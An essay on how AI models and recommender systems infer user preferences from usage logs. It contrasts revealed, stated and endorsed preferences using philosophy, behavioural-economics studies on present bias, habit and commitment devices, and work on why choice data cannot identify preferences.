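# Revealed and endorsed preferences in the usage logs that personalize AI models

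## What a log records and what a person endorses

AI assistants and recommender systems adapt to their users largely by learning from usage logs, which are stored records of what each user asked for, clicked on, edited, rated or came back to. Engineers call it personalization when a system uses information about a user to change its behavior toward her. Personalization faces an old problem from economics and philosophy. People often do things they would not defend on reflection, and they also say things about themselves that their conduct does not support. A system that fits its log closely can therefore strengthen a habit the user would like to lose, while a system that relies on what she says about herself may override choices she had good reasons to make.

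Suppose a student who is learning to program tells her assistant that she wants to learn to solve problems herself. In 34 of the next 40 logged sessions she asks for the finished solution, and in the other six she asks for a hint. Her situation is ordinary. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) lists students seeking homework help first among the people who use such models, and it includes over-reliance and deskilling among the open questions about users.

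The assistant might conclude that she prefers finished solutions and that it should supply them faster, even before she asks. It might instead conclude that she wants to learn and that it should hold the solution back, which would mean refusing her something she requested 34 times. A friend would first want to know whether she cared about these problems or was doing compulsory exercises the night before a deadline, and whether she meant the remark about learning or was saying the kind of thing students tell tutors.

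The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". Here X is a finished solution and Y is a hint. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what a person chose or did. A stated preference is one she reports when asked, whether or not she has thought about it. An endorsed preference is one she would stand by after informed reflection.

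Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences often agree, and then the distinction isn't needed. A smoker who lights up every morning, and who says after much thought that she wishes she didn't, has a revealed preference that conflicts with her stated and endorsed ones. Sometimes only the stated preference differs, as when a man tells his friends that he would like to read more history but reads detective novels every night and, on thinking it over, finds that they suit him very well. A person's words and choices can also agree and both be mistaken. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two of them are incompatible. For the student, all three preferences might differ. She chooses finished solutions and says that she wants to solve every problem unaided, but after checking how much she has retained,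 she could conclude that she would rather study one finished solution and then write the next program alone.

Saying something is also an act, which complicates the contrast between words and behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to read a person's answer about her preferences. One treats it as verbal behavior, on a par with everything else she does, and the other as an introspective report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The log records the student's remark about learning as a typed message either way, but how much the remark should count depends on the reading.

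### What consistent choices establish

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the method of deriving preferences from choices in 1938. Earlier economists had explained choice by the pursuit of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure and argued that economists should use only rankings. Samuelson went further, hoping to free the theory of consumer behavior "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). The older theory gave preference some content, such as satisfaction, and derived choice from it. Revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, starts from choice and treats the preference order as a formal representation of it.

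Let C(B) be the set of options that a person is willing to take from a menu B. An observer counts X as at least as good as Y for her if X is in C(B) for some menu B that also contains Y. The usual consistency condition on her choices is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she is willing to take X from one menu that contains Y, then on any other menu that contains both, she is willing to take Y only if she is also willing to take X. If her choices satisfy this condition on every menu that can be built from a finite set of options, the observer can rank all the options, with ties allowed, so that she always takes one of the highest-ranked options on the menu.

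Real data never cover every menu. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved the theorem that makes the idea testable for purchases at known prices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a version in which a dataset fits a consumer who maximizes a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no revealed preference cycle with a strict relation in it. Suppose bread costs 2 and cheese costs 1, and a shopper buys two loaves. The next day the prices swap and she buys two cheeses. Each day she spent 4 and could have bought the other basket for 2, so each basket is revealed as strictly preferred to the other. This is a cycle, so no increasing utility function fits both days.

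"Utility" in this theorem is only a name for numbers that reproduce the choices. An addict who takes the drug at every opportunity satisfies the weak axiom, and so would the student if she had asked for the finished solution all 40 times. The theorem doesn't show whether the top-ranked option is good for the chooser, or whether she approves of ranking it first. Samuelson himself disavowed any connection between utility in his sense and welfare in a 1937 paper on how people discount the future.

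Breaking the axiom shows equally little. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. In another, a visitor stays for tea at a friend's house, but on the next visit leaves in a hurry because the friend offers a choice of tea and cocaine. Both people have good reasons for violating the consistency conditions.

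Amartya Sen objected in 1977 that economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests and welfare, his view of what ought to be done, and his actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. People also choose out of concern for others, or from loyalty to a tradition or a moral idea, so an ordering that closely matches their choices will tend to differ from one that reflects their own welfare.

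Revealed preference is still useful. Some philosophers hold that economists are often right to leave the causes of choice unexamined, given what they want to explain. If the assistant's only job were to guess the student's 41st request, 34 out of 40 would be a good basis for the guess, unlike her remark about learning. But the assistant also has to decide how to answer the request, and what she thinks of her own habit matters to that decision.

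### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt defined terms for this in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be her will. A doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving for a drug, but does not want to take it, has the second-order desire without the volition. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) illustrate the volition with "I want to want to concentrate on my work," a case close to the student's.

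Frankfurt describes three drug addicts who behave alike. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. The wanton addict may have conflicting desires, but he has never considered which of them he wants to act on. The student's log would show the same 34 requests out of 40 whichever addict she resembled. If she is an unwilling user, she regrets most of those requests, and they may result from present bias, the extra weight that people give to immediate costs and benefits. If she is a willing user, she has decided that programs are a means to an end and is glad to get them quickly. If she is a wanton, her remark about learning didn't express a considered view, and she doesn't yet have an endorsed preference to discover.

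Frankfurt (2005) later described the same capacity more loosely, as approving or disapproving of what we notice ourselves feeling. He thought it a mixed blessing, because the inner division that makes it possible also makes us less spontaneous. Economists have also tried to model it. Ji's *Preference over preferences* splits a second-order preference into an ideal preference over outcomes and a rule for assessing the act of choosing, so a person can feel guilt or pride about that act. Under this model, a student could like having the finished solution but dislike being the one who asks for it, and she might choose best by her own standards when that option is unavailable.

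Second-order desires have weaknesses as a test of endorsement. Teaching notes from Pomona College raise the questions of why the test should stop at the second order, when there could be a third or a fourth, and whether a second-order desire is always what the person really wants. For example, someone whose parents taught her to be ashamed of idleness may want to be rid of a sensible desire to rest. As Scanlon reads them, Frankfurt's later articles turn to which higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly, but a person can do that and still be badly informed.

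### The ideal advisor

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), starts by giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of her own constitution, history and circumstances. He then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were about to find herself in A's position. What A+ wants for herself may not be useful to A. A+ has no wish for more information, for example, because she already has all of it, and the fully informed student would have little reason to do programming exercises. She could still want her uninformed counterpart to do them.

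Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would upset his stomach further, while clear liquids would soon help. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that Lonnie would find clear liquids distasteful, but would still want him to want them. Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and that Lonnie-Plus's verdict follows from those facts.

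David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's good is based on her desires should want to improve those desires first. We repair a watch so that it shows the correct time, but if desires themselves make things good, there seems to be nothing for better desires to get right. Sobel replies that information gives the person an accurate idea of what an option would be like. Similarly, a careful ice cream tester can have people cleanse their palates between flavors without having any opinion about which flavor should win. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it justifies adding some information without settling how much.

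Full information may be more than one person can hold. To compare possible lives, the advisor would have to know each from the inside, and living from one point of view excludes living from a conflicting one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, credits this argument to Connie Rosati and to Sobel's earlier work, and thinks it succeeds against the account as it stands. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati, discusses the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that no independent personality remained to prefer either. Norlin grants that Rosati finds vexing problems but denies that she proves the advisor impossible.

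Rosati also doubts the advisor's authority. If the advisor has acquired an empathy that the actual person lacks, the person may say that the advisor is not really her, and feel no more bound by the advice than a chocolate-hater feels bound to order the pie that a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would choose. Shemmer questions the advisor's goodwill, since an advisor who wants leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self might merely wish to see her suffer. Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory is meant to define. Shemmer's minimal requirement is that the person, or at least somebody she has good reason to trust, could in principle see the justification for the advice.

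A less demanding standard avoids most of these problems. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati also describes more modest "ordinary optimal conditions", in which the person is not upset and has whatever information is available. "Informed reflection" in the definition of an endorsed preference requires no more than that. The student should know the relevant facts that someone could actually show her, such as the count of 34 out of 40 and her marks in an exam she sat without the assistant. She should think about this one preference when she is calm, without surveying every life she might lead. She can then judge it herself, and nobody has to consult a stranger with superhuman knowledge.

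The lower standard has drawbacks. A calm and well-informed person can still be wrong about what is good for her, so her endorsing something does not prove that it is good for her. She may also reach different conclusions from one week to the next. Railton noticed a further problem with any version of the idea. Giving people information, or merely getting them to reflect on their preferences, tends to change the preferences they express. And because the definition concerns what she would stand by, she may have an endorsed preference that she has never put into words. Outsiders who guess at it can be accused of paternalism.

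### What an assistant's log holds

Each kind of entry in an assistant's log corresponds to a particular act.

| Entry | Act that it records | The student, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asking for something at a given moment | Asks for a complete sorting program at 11 p.m. |
| Rephrasing | Asking again in other words after seeing an output | Drops "explain how" and asks for "just the code" |
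| Accepted output | Copying, inserting or running an output unchanged | Pastes the program into her assignment |
| Edited output | Changing an output before using it | Renames the variables |
| Rating | Pressing a button or giving a score | Gives a thumbs-up when the program runs |
| Session length | Keeping a conversation going for some period | Leaves after four minutes |
| Return | Opening the assistant again after an absence | Comes back the next evening with the next exercise |

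A request is the closest of these to a choice in Samuelson's sense, but the log seldom records the alternatives. The student may have weighed a hint against a solution, or she may never have thought of asking for a hint. A rephrased request shows that she wanted something other than what she got, but not whether the first answer was bad or merely slower to use. People accept some outputs after studying them closely and others without reading them. They edit outputs to correct a mistake they have understood, or to make the work look like their own.

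A rating given on the spot is immediate approval, a reaction that comes before the person knows the consequences, such as the student's thumbs-up at 11 p.m., before the exam. Her opinion of the same answer after the exam is a delayed evaluation, and the log includes it only if somebody asks her or she happens to mention it. Session length and return visits are measures of engagement, the general term for measured use of a system. A four-minute session may mean that the assistant solved her problem quickly or that she gave up. She may come back because the last session taught her something or because she still cannot do the exercises alone.

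The log also includes, as one message, her remark that she wants to learn. A system that counted every message equally would weigh that remark and six requests for hints against 34 requests for finished solutions. Some assistants can also keep such a remark in memory, which is stored text about a user that the assistant reads again in later conversations.

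## Why people act in ways they do not endorse

The student who said she wanted to learn may have asked for 34 finished solutions for several reasons. She may plan to work alone but give in once the exercise is in front of her. She may ask out of habit, or because the assistant writes the whole program unless she tells it not to. She may overestimate how much time a request saves. Or her classmates may hand in polished programs, so that she would fall behind if she stopped asking. These causes can act together, and they leave similar entries in the log. It is also possible that she would make the same requests after careful thought.

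### Present bias

Economists often describe present bias with a formula known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, write it in this form:

U = u₀ + β Σ δᵗ uₜ

Here u₀ is the satisfaction a person gets now, uₜ is the satisfaction she will get t periods from now, and the sum runs over all future periods. Costs count as negative satisfaction. The factor δ applies an ordinary discount that grows with each period of waiting. The factor β, which is at most 1, applies an extra discount to everything that doesn't happen right away.

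Suppose a programming exercise takes the student 6 units of effort on the day she does it and gives her a gain in ability worth 10 units a week later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. When she plans the exercise in advance, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so she halves both, and the exercise is worth doing because its value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. On the day itself, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the value falls to 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 and she asks for the solution instead. The log records that request but not her plan.

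Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal. If β were 1, planning further ahead would multiply the cost and the benefit by the same factor, so the sign of the total would stay the same. But the formula doesn't establish that the plan is right and the action wrong. One reason to favor the plan is that she would judge the exercise worth doing on every earlier day, and judges otherwise only on the day itself. A reason to doubt the plan is that it is easy to assign hard work to one's future self.

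Read and van Leeuwen tested the prediction on 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack for a set time the following week. The options were apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. When they returned a week later, they let everyone choose again from all the snacks. About half had chosen an unhealthy snack in advance, and about 83 percent took one on the day. Roughly 70 percent of those who had planned on fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, but only about 5 percent of those who had planned on an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. If people had merely been undecided, more of them should have switched to fruit.

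A later Dutch study found the same pattern but a much weaker effect. *Making snack food choices* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reports that about half of the participants said they would pick an apple or a banana over a candy bar or a waffle, and 27 percent switched when the snacks arrived a week later. More than 90 percent of those who had intended to eat something unhealthy did so. The direction of the effect therefore looks more reliable than its size. Some people may also have named fruit without fully meaning it, because a stranger was asking.

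### Logs that contain the plan

A few services store what people intended as well as what they did. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied one of them, Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted and could hold three discs at a time for as long as they liked. They listed films to watch later, but picked which disc to watch on the evening itself. The researchers had 145 volunteers rate films as "should" films, which offer long-term benefits, or "want" films, which offer immediate ones. They used these ratings to estimate a score for every film in the library.

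They then examined 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months. Customers who received two films in succession returned them in reverse order 13.3 percent of the time when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3 percent of the time when it was less of one. The estimates also imply that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

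These differences are small. In regressions for individual customers, only 55 percent of customers showed an effect in the predicted direction, compared with about half expected by chance. The comparison of pairs probably understates the effect, because some customers had already watched the first film before the second arrived. Milkman and colleagues also found that customers delayed "should" films less as they gained experience with the service. This is evidence against the explanation that people sensibly save demanding films for evenings when they are fresh, because experience should not change that habit.

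Payment records can also show what people planned to do. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) uses data from an American service that sells short dramas in episodes of about a minute. Viewers top up their accounts from a menu on which the price isn't proportional to the amount, so the amount they buy is a clue to how much they expect to watch. Bao infers that they watch 23 more episodes than they intended, an excess of 82 percent. He argues that this happens because temptation lasts for several minutes while an episode lasts for one, so each episode ends while the urge to continue is still strong.

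Estimated excess viewing has barely changed between versions of the paper, but the estimated length of the temptation has risen from Bao's original 6.6 minutes to 11.2 in the newer abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). A viewer who buys a little to try a series and then loves it also watches more than she first expected. The 82 percent figure therefore depends on how well the model separates temptation from pleasant surprise.

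### Habit and cues

Habits make past decisions affect later ones, whereas present bias can distort even a single decision. In economics, a good is habit-forming if using it today increases demand for it tomorrow. Once a habit has formed, a cue such as waking up or getting stuck on a problem may be enough to trigger the behavior.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit and self-control separately. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. This group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a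 day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The difference that remained without payment is evidence of habit.

The researchers also gave a randomly chosen 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately. Limits were optional, but 78 percent set limits tight enough to restrict their use, and access to the tool reduced average use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

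To estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which a person values an app more when it is in front of her than when she plans her use. Past use also raises present demand. In the model, removing the temptation would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. That is more than twice the measured effect of the limits, because using the apps less today also makes people want them less later.

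The 31 percent is an average that hides large differences between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The sample wasn't representative of American adults, and the surveys led participants step by step through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Short videos have also become far more common since 2020. But if the estimate is roughly right, people would have chosen more than two thirds of their recorded use in advance. Treating the whole log as weakness of will would then misclassify more minutes than treating all of it as endorsed.

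Similar evidence is now appearing for AI assistants. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had some participants do two small tasks with a chatbot and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for the others. This carryover appeared within a single session, so it is at most the beginning of a habit. In interviews and surveys for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults described a more settled habit. One said AI was the first thing that came to mind when a question arose.

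Hamsa Bastani and her co-authors followed more than 200 students in chess clubs for three months, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. Every student received automatic tips at important moments, and one of two groups could also ask for more help, including the best next move. That group used the option sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for a move every three or four turns. Their performance improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for students who received only automatic tips. They told interviewers they had known that too much help would hurt their learning. One said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." These students resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, although the log of button presses would also fit a student who had simply found that the button worked well.

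The type of request can be informative. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61 percent of the participants who had an assistant said they used it mainly to get answers, and 27 percent said they used it for hints or clarification. Those who asked for answers later did worse without help than every other group, and worse than they had done on an earlier test. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so part of the gap between groups may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers. Still, the student's 34 requests for solutions should be counted separately from the six for hints.

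### Inattention and defaults

People can know something and still fail to act on it. Allcott and colleagues told participants about the payments for reduced phone use three weeks before the payments began. Anyone who understood their own habits had a reason to cut down early, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. The participants did understand their habits, since they predicted quite accurately how the payments would affect their use after the payments ended. Yet during those three weeks they reduced their use by only 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take habit fully into account, and possibly not at all. The researchers conclude that people are aware of habit formation but behave as if they were not paying attention to it.

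Defaults, meaning what happens if the user does nothing, have more influence when users aren't paying attention. When a video service automatically plays the next episode, the log records another half hour of viewing that nobody decided to watch. A bill introduced by US Senator Josh Hawley in 2019 would have banned autoplay and endless scrolling on social media and limited use to 30 minutes a day unless the user changed the limit. Under such a law, a user who never opened the settings page would leave a very different log, even though her tastes would be the same.

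Assistants also have defaults. If the student types "sorting program" and pastes in the complete code that comes back, she chose the two words, but the assistant's default determined that she got complete code. An entry is better evidence of her preference if she had to act to override the default, for example by adding "don't show me the code". Nobody can make that distinction later unless the log stores what the default was at the time.

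### Wrong predictions

Some people act against their considered wishes because they misjudge what an option will give them. Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would do various small tasks alone or with AI, and gave a different group the same tasks and a chatbot. The first group predicted they would use AI on 33 percent of the tasks, and the second group used it on 47 percent. For the easy tasks, the figures were 20 and 38 percent. More than a fifth of the second group consulted the chatbot on questions for which almost nobody in the first group had expected to need it, such as adding 27 and 56.

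In a second experiment, people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easy tasks it made people 10 seconds slower, partly because writing or pasting a prompt took longer than doing the sum. Because the predictions and the behavior came from different people, the study can't identify any individual's mistake, and participants may have used the chatbot simply because it was on the screen. Even so, a log of arithmetic questions is poor evidence that the users gained anything from asking. They may want a quick answer, as they appear to, and be wrong about how to get it.

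Experience corrects some of these errors. The film renters, for example, learned to postpone their documentaries less. But in the third experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just used AI were more likely than others to believe it saved time on easy tasks, so practice made this mistake worse.

Plans can be mistaken too. Read and van Leeuwen asked employees to choose a snack for the following week, some just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most were hungry. Among those who would receive the snack after lunch, 26 percent chose an unhealthy one if they had just eaten, and 44 percent if they were hungry when asked. Their hunger when choosing affected the choice, even though it would be irrelevant by the time they got the snack. Read and van Leeuwen also cite earlier experiments in which people expected to want more variety in their snacks than they did when the time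 came. Similarly, somebody who lists ten kinds of film and then watches comedies every night for a month may have predicted their tastes wrongly and still be happy with what they watched.

Misprediction doesn't fully explain why people changed their minds about snacks, though. Some people made both choices after lunch, so they could use their current appetite to predict what they would want later. Unhealthy snacks still rose from 26 percent to about 70 percent of their choices. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know how strong the desire is, and they demand restraint from their future selves that they don't demand now.

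### Using what everyone else uses

Social pressure can lead people to use an app heavily and regret it, even without any lapse of self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) offered more than 1,000 American college students choices with real money at stake. They first measured how much each user would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. The averages were $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If the other participants at their university were also being asked to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, they asked how much users valued switching the app off for all participants at their university, themselves included. On average, users were willing to pay $24 to switch off TikTok and $6 to switch off Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram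 users would have paid something.

These amounts are compatible. If a campus without TikTok is worth zero to a student, then on the averages above, a campus with TikTok is worth −$24 to her as a user and −$79 as the only non-user. Using it is therefore worth $55 to her, and she opens it every day. Most methods for valuing a product measure only this $55, because they take everyone else's behavior as fixed.

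A later brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished gone. It was the main motive for 40 percent of these users on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram. People who didn't use the apps were willing to pay even more to be rid of them. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, whose users lose little if a friend also has a map. The average user of those apps wanted them to exist.

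The exact amounts should be treated with some caution. Only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants thought the campus-wide Instagram shutdown had about a 45 percent chance of happening, although those who thought it more likely valued it more. Asking users directly also ranked the apps differently than the amounts did, with 33 percent of TikTok users saying they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. The evidence that many people use platforms they would prefer did not exist is therefore stronger than the evidence about which app is worse.

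A student in such a trap may endorse her own use, given what her friends do, but reject the situation that makes it sensible. If her phone responded to that objection by blocking TikTok for her alone, she would be worse off by her own judgment. A log of one person's behavior can't show this objection, because she never had the option she prefers.

### Heavy use as a consistent plan

The most serious alternative to all these explanations is the theory of rational addiction, which the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. They assumed that a person knows from the start that using something now will make her want more of it later, and chooses what she considers the best plan for her consumption over time. That plan may include increasing use, as it does for somebody who takes up the piano. The student might expect that programmers of her generation will always have assistants,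 and so think she should become quick at using one. On this reading, her 34 requests are practice, and she made her remark about solving problems herself out of politeness.

The theory applies to much of ordinary life, and a record of heavy and growing use is as consistent with it as with a loss of control. But it makes two testable predictions. A consistent planner should react in advance to a change she knows is coming, and she should never pay to remove her own options, because she trusts herself to choose well among them.

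People responded only weakly to the announced payments for reduced phone use, which counts against the first prediction. Allcott and colleagues point out that an early reaction to a coming price change is compatible with a great deal of inattention, although some earlier studies had treated any such reaction as support for rational addiction.

Demand for commitment devices, tools that people use to restrict their own later choices, counts against the second, because a person with no self-control problem has no reason to want them. Participants in the phone experiment were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the time limits for three weeks. When they compared the payment scheme with a fixed sum of money, 24 percent said they valued the scheme more because they wanted an incentive to cut down. *SwitchTube* (2026) notes that designers have built hundreds of tools with which people can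 restrict their own use of digital media.

People may want a commitment device that doesn't help them. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that many students chose to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not raise the number who finished their tasks. Other researchers have warned that people may accept such offers to please the experimenter or because they are confused. That explanation is less convincing for the phone results, because participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and those who used the limits more also reported more trouble with self-control.

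Most commitment devices attract far fewer users than the phone limits did. When Acland and Chow offered players of an online game a way to limit their play, about 25 percent used it. Sessions became 2.8 percent shorter and 6.1 percent less frequent. If lack of self-control were a serious problem for most players, one might expect more of them to accept free help. A defender of Becker and Murphy can say that the other three quarters were playing as much as they meant to.

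That inference is weaker than it looks, because people who wrongly believe they will stop in time see no need for a limit, and people who know they won't may still worry about being locked out when they have a good reason to continue. According to *SwitchTube*, stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but people refuse tools that are too strict. Low take-up is therefore not enough to tell whether a user is contented or overconfident. Asking people directly gives better evidence of contentment. In the phone experiment, about 42 percent of participants expressed no wish to change how much time they spent on their phones. Allcott and colleagues also stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a lot from having it.

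Self-control can also be a burden when it succeeds. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher who can work unaided and learn, or use AI and do better immediately. If resisting AI takes effort, having it available can make her worse off even if she never uses it and her log is empty. The model also allows for cases in which AI leads her to learn more. Because resisting can take effort, the six evenings on which the student asked only for a hint were not necessarily easier for her than the others.

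Her assistant could offer to hide finished solutions until she had worked on a problem for ten minutes. If she turned that setting on and left it on through exam season, rational addiction would be hard to defend as an explanation for her 34 requests. If she ignored the offer, she might be happy with her habits, or she might be sure that she would do better next week.

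## What choices alone cannot show

Anyone who infers a preference from behavior has to assume something about how the person chooses. If the student always picks what she thinks best, her 34 requests show that she usually thought a finished solution best. If she gives in to temptation on most evenings, she may have thought a hint best every time. Economists call this an identification problem, because many combinations of a preference and a way of choosing fit the same behavior.

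Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods that economics and machine learning have developed for working backward from choices to preferences. Both fields rely heavily on the same formula. For a single decision, it gives the probability that a person takes option a as

P(a) = exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ exp(v(b)/σ)

Here v(a) is the value of option a to her, the sum is over all available options, and σ measures how erratic her choices look to an observer. If σ is 1, then in the best fit to the student's log, the value of a solution is ln(34/6) ≈ 1.73 higher than the value of a hint.

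But 1.73 is the solution's total advantage over a hint at the moment she asks for it. She might endorse all of that advantage and feel no temptation. Or a solution might be worth 1 less than a hint by her own standards, while she feels a temptation of 2.73 toward it. Both cases add up to 1.73, so the log doesn't show how much of the total she endorses.

The six hints are ambiguous too. Economists usually derive the formula by assuming that people always choose the best option, but for reasons an observer can't fully see, such as having a free evening. In machine learning, the same formula often represents noisy rationality, meaning that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one by mistake. The formula would therefore fit equally well whether the six hints were right for those evenings or were mistakes.

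### Why a simple explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that scientists' usual preference for the simplest theory that fits the data doesn't help to infer a person's preferences from her behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action in every situation according to what she wants. The planner is her way of choosing, biases included. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what she does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits her behavior if p(R) = π.

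"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. Any set of wants is therefore compatible with any behavior. More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

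Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of it. By this measure, some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. The student might want nothing and merely follow her rule, want exactly what she does at every moment and choose perfectly, or hate everything she does and always pick the worst option. A programmer who already had her policy could write any of these with a few extra lines of code. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself, since running the planner on the reward function generates the policy.

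Reversing both the wants and the planner also leaves behavior unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Suppose the student wants to learn but often fails to act on that want. Her behavior also fits an account that is about as simple, in which she wants to avoid learning and her planner works against her wants.

One limit of this argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and the results assume a language that can express these operations briefly. Another is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. Their main reason is that human biases are full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of somebody's biases would have to include such facts. Even without this conjecture, the reversal shows that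 a rule favoring simplicity can't tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

People still judge one another's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a roughly sensible choice. If we assume that people rarely hate everything they do, we can rule out the student who always picks the worst option. If we assume that someone who breaks her own plan usually still wanted it to succeed, we have reason to favor the tempted student over the contented one. The theorem doesn't make all readings of her behavior equally plausible, but the grounds for ranking them, including these two assumptions, have to come from outside the log.

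### What forty sessions show

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the possibilities to two. Under hypothesis A, the student endorses getting solutions and asks for one in 90 percent of sessions. Under hypothesis B, she endorses learning but is tempted, and asks for one in 80 percent. If sessions are independent, the log favors A over B by the ratio

(0.9/0.8)³⁴ × (0.1/0.2)⁶ ≈ 0.86

Each request for a solution slightly favors A, and each request for a hint favors B by two to one. If the assistant began with even odds, after forty sessions it should give A a probability of about 0.46, so it has learned very little.

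That is partly bad luck, because 34 falls almost exactly between what the two hypotheses predict. With 36 requests for solutions, the odds would have been about 4.3 to 1 in favor of A, and with 32, about 5.9 to 1 in favor of B. A longer log would also help if the assumed rates were right. If A were true and she asked for solutions in 360 of 400 sessions, the odds in favor of A would exceed two million to one.

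But nobody knows the rates. A tempted student might give in 90 percent of the time, while one who endorses solutions might enjoy a puzzle now and then and ask for them only 80 percent of the time. The same forty sessions would then favor A, with a probability of 0.54, and every later session would shift the odds in the opposite direction from before. If both kinds of student asked for solutions 85 percent of the time, the sessions would never change the odds. With a long log, the assistant could estimate her rate precisely and still not know which kind of student she is. It could estimate the rates from other students only if it had another way to know which of them endorsed their requests.

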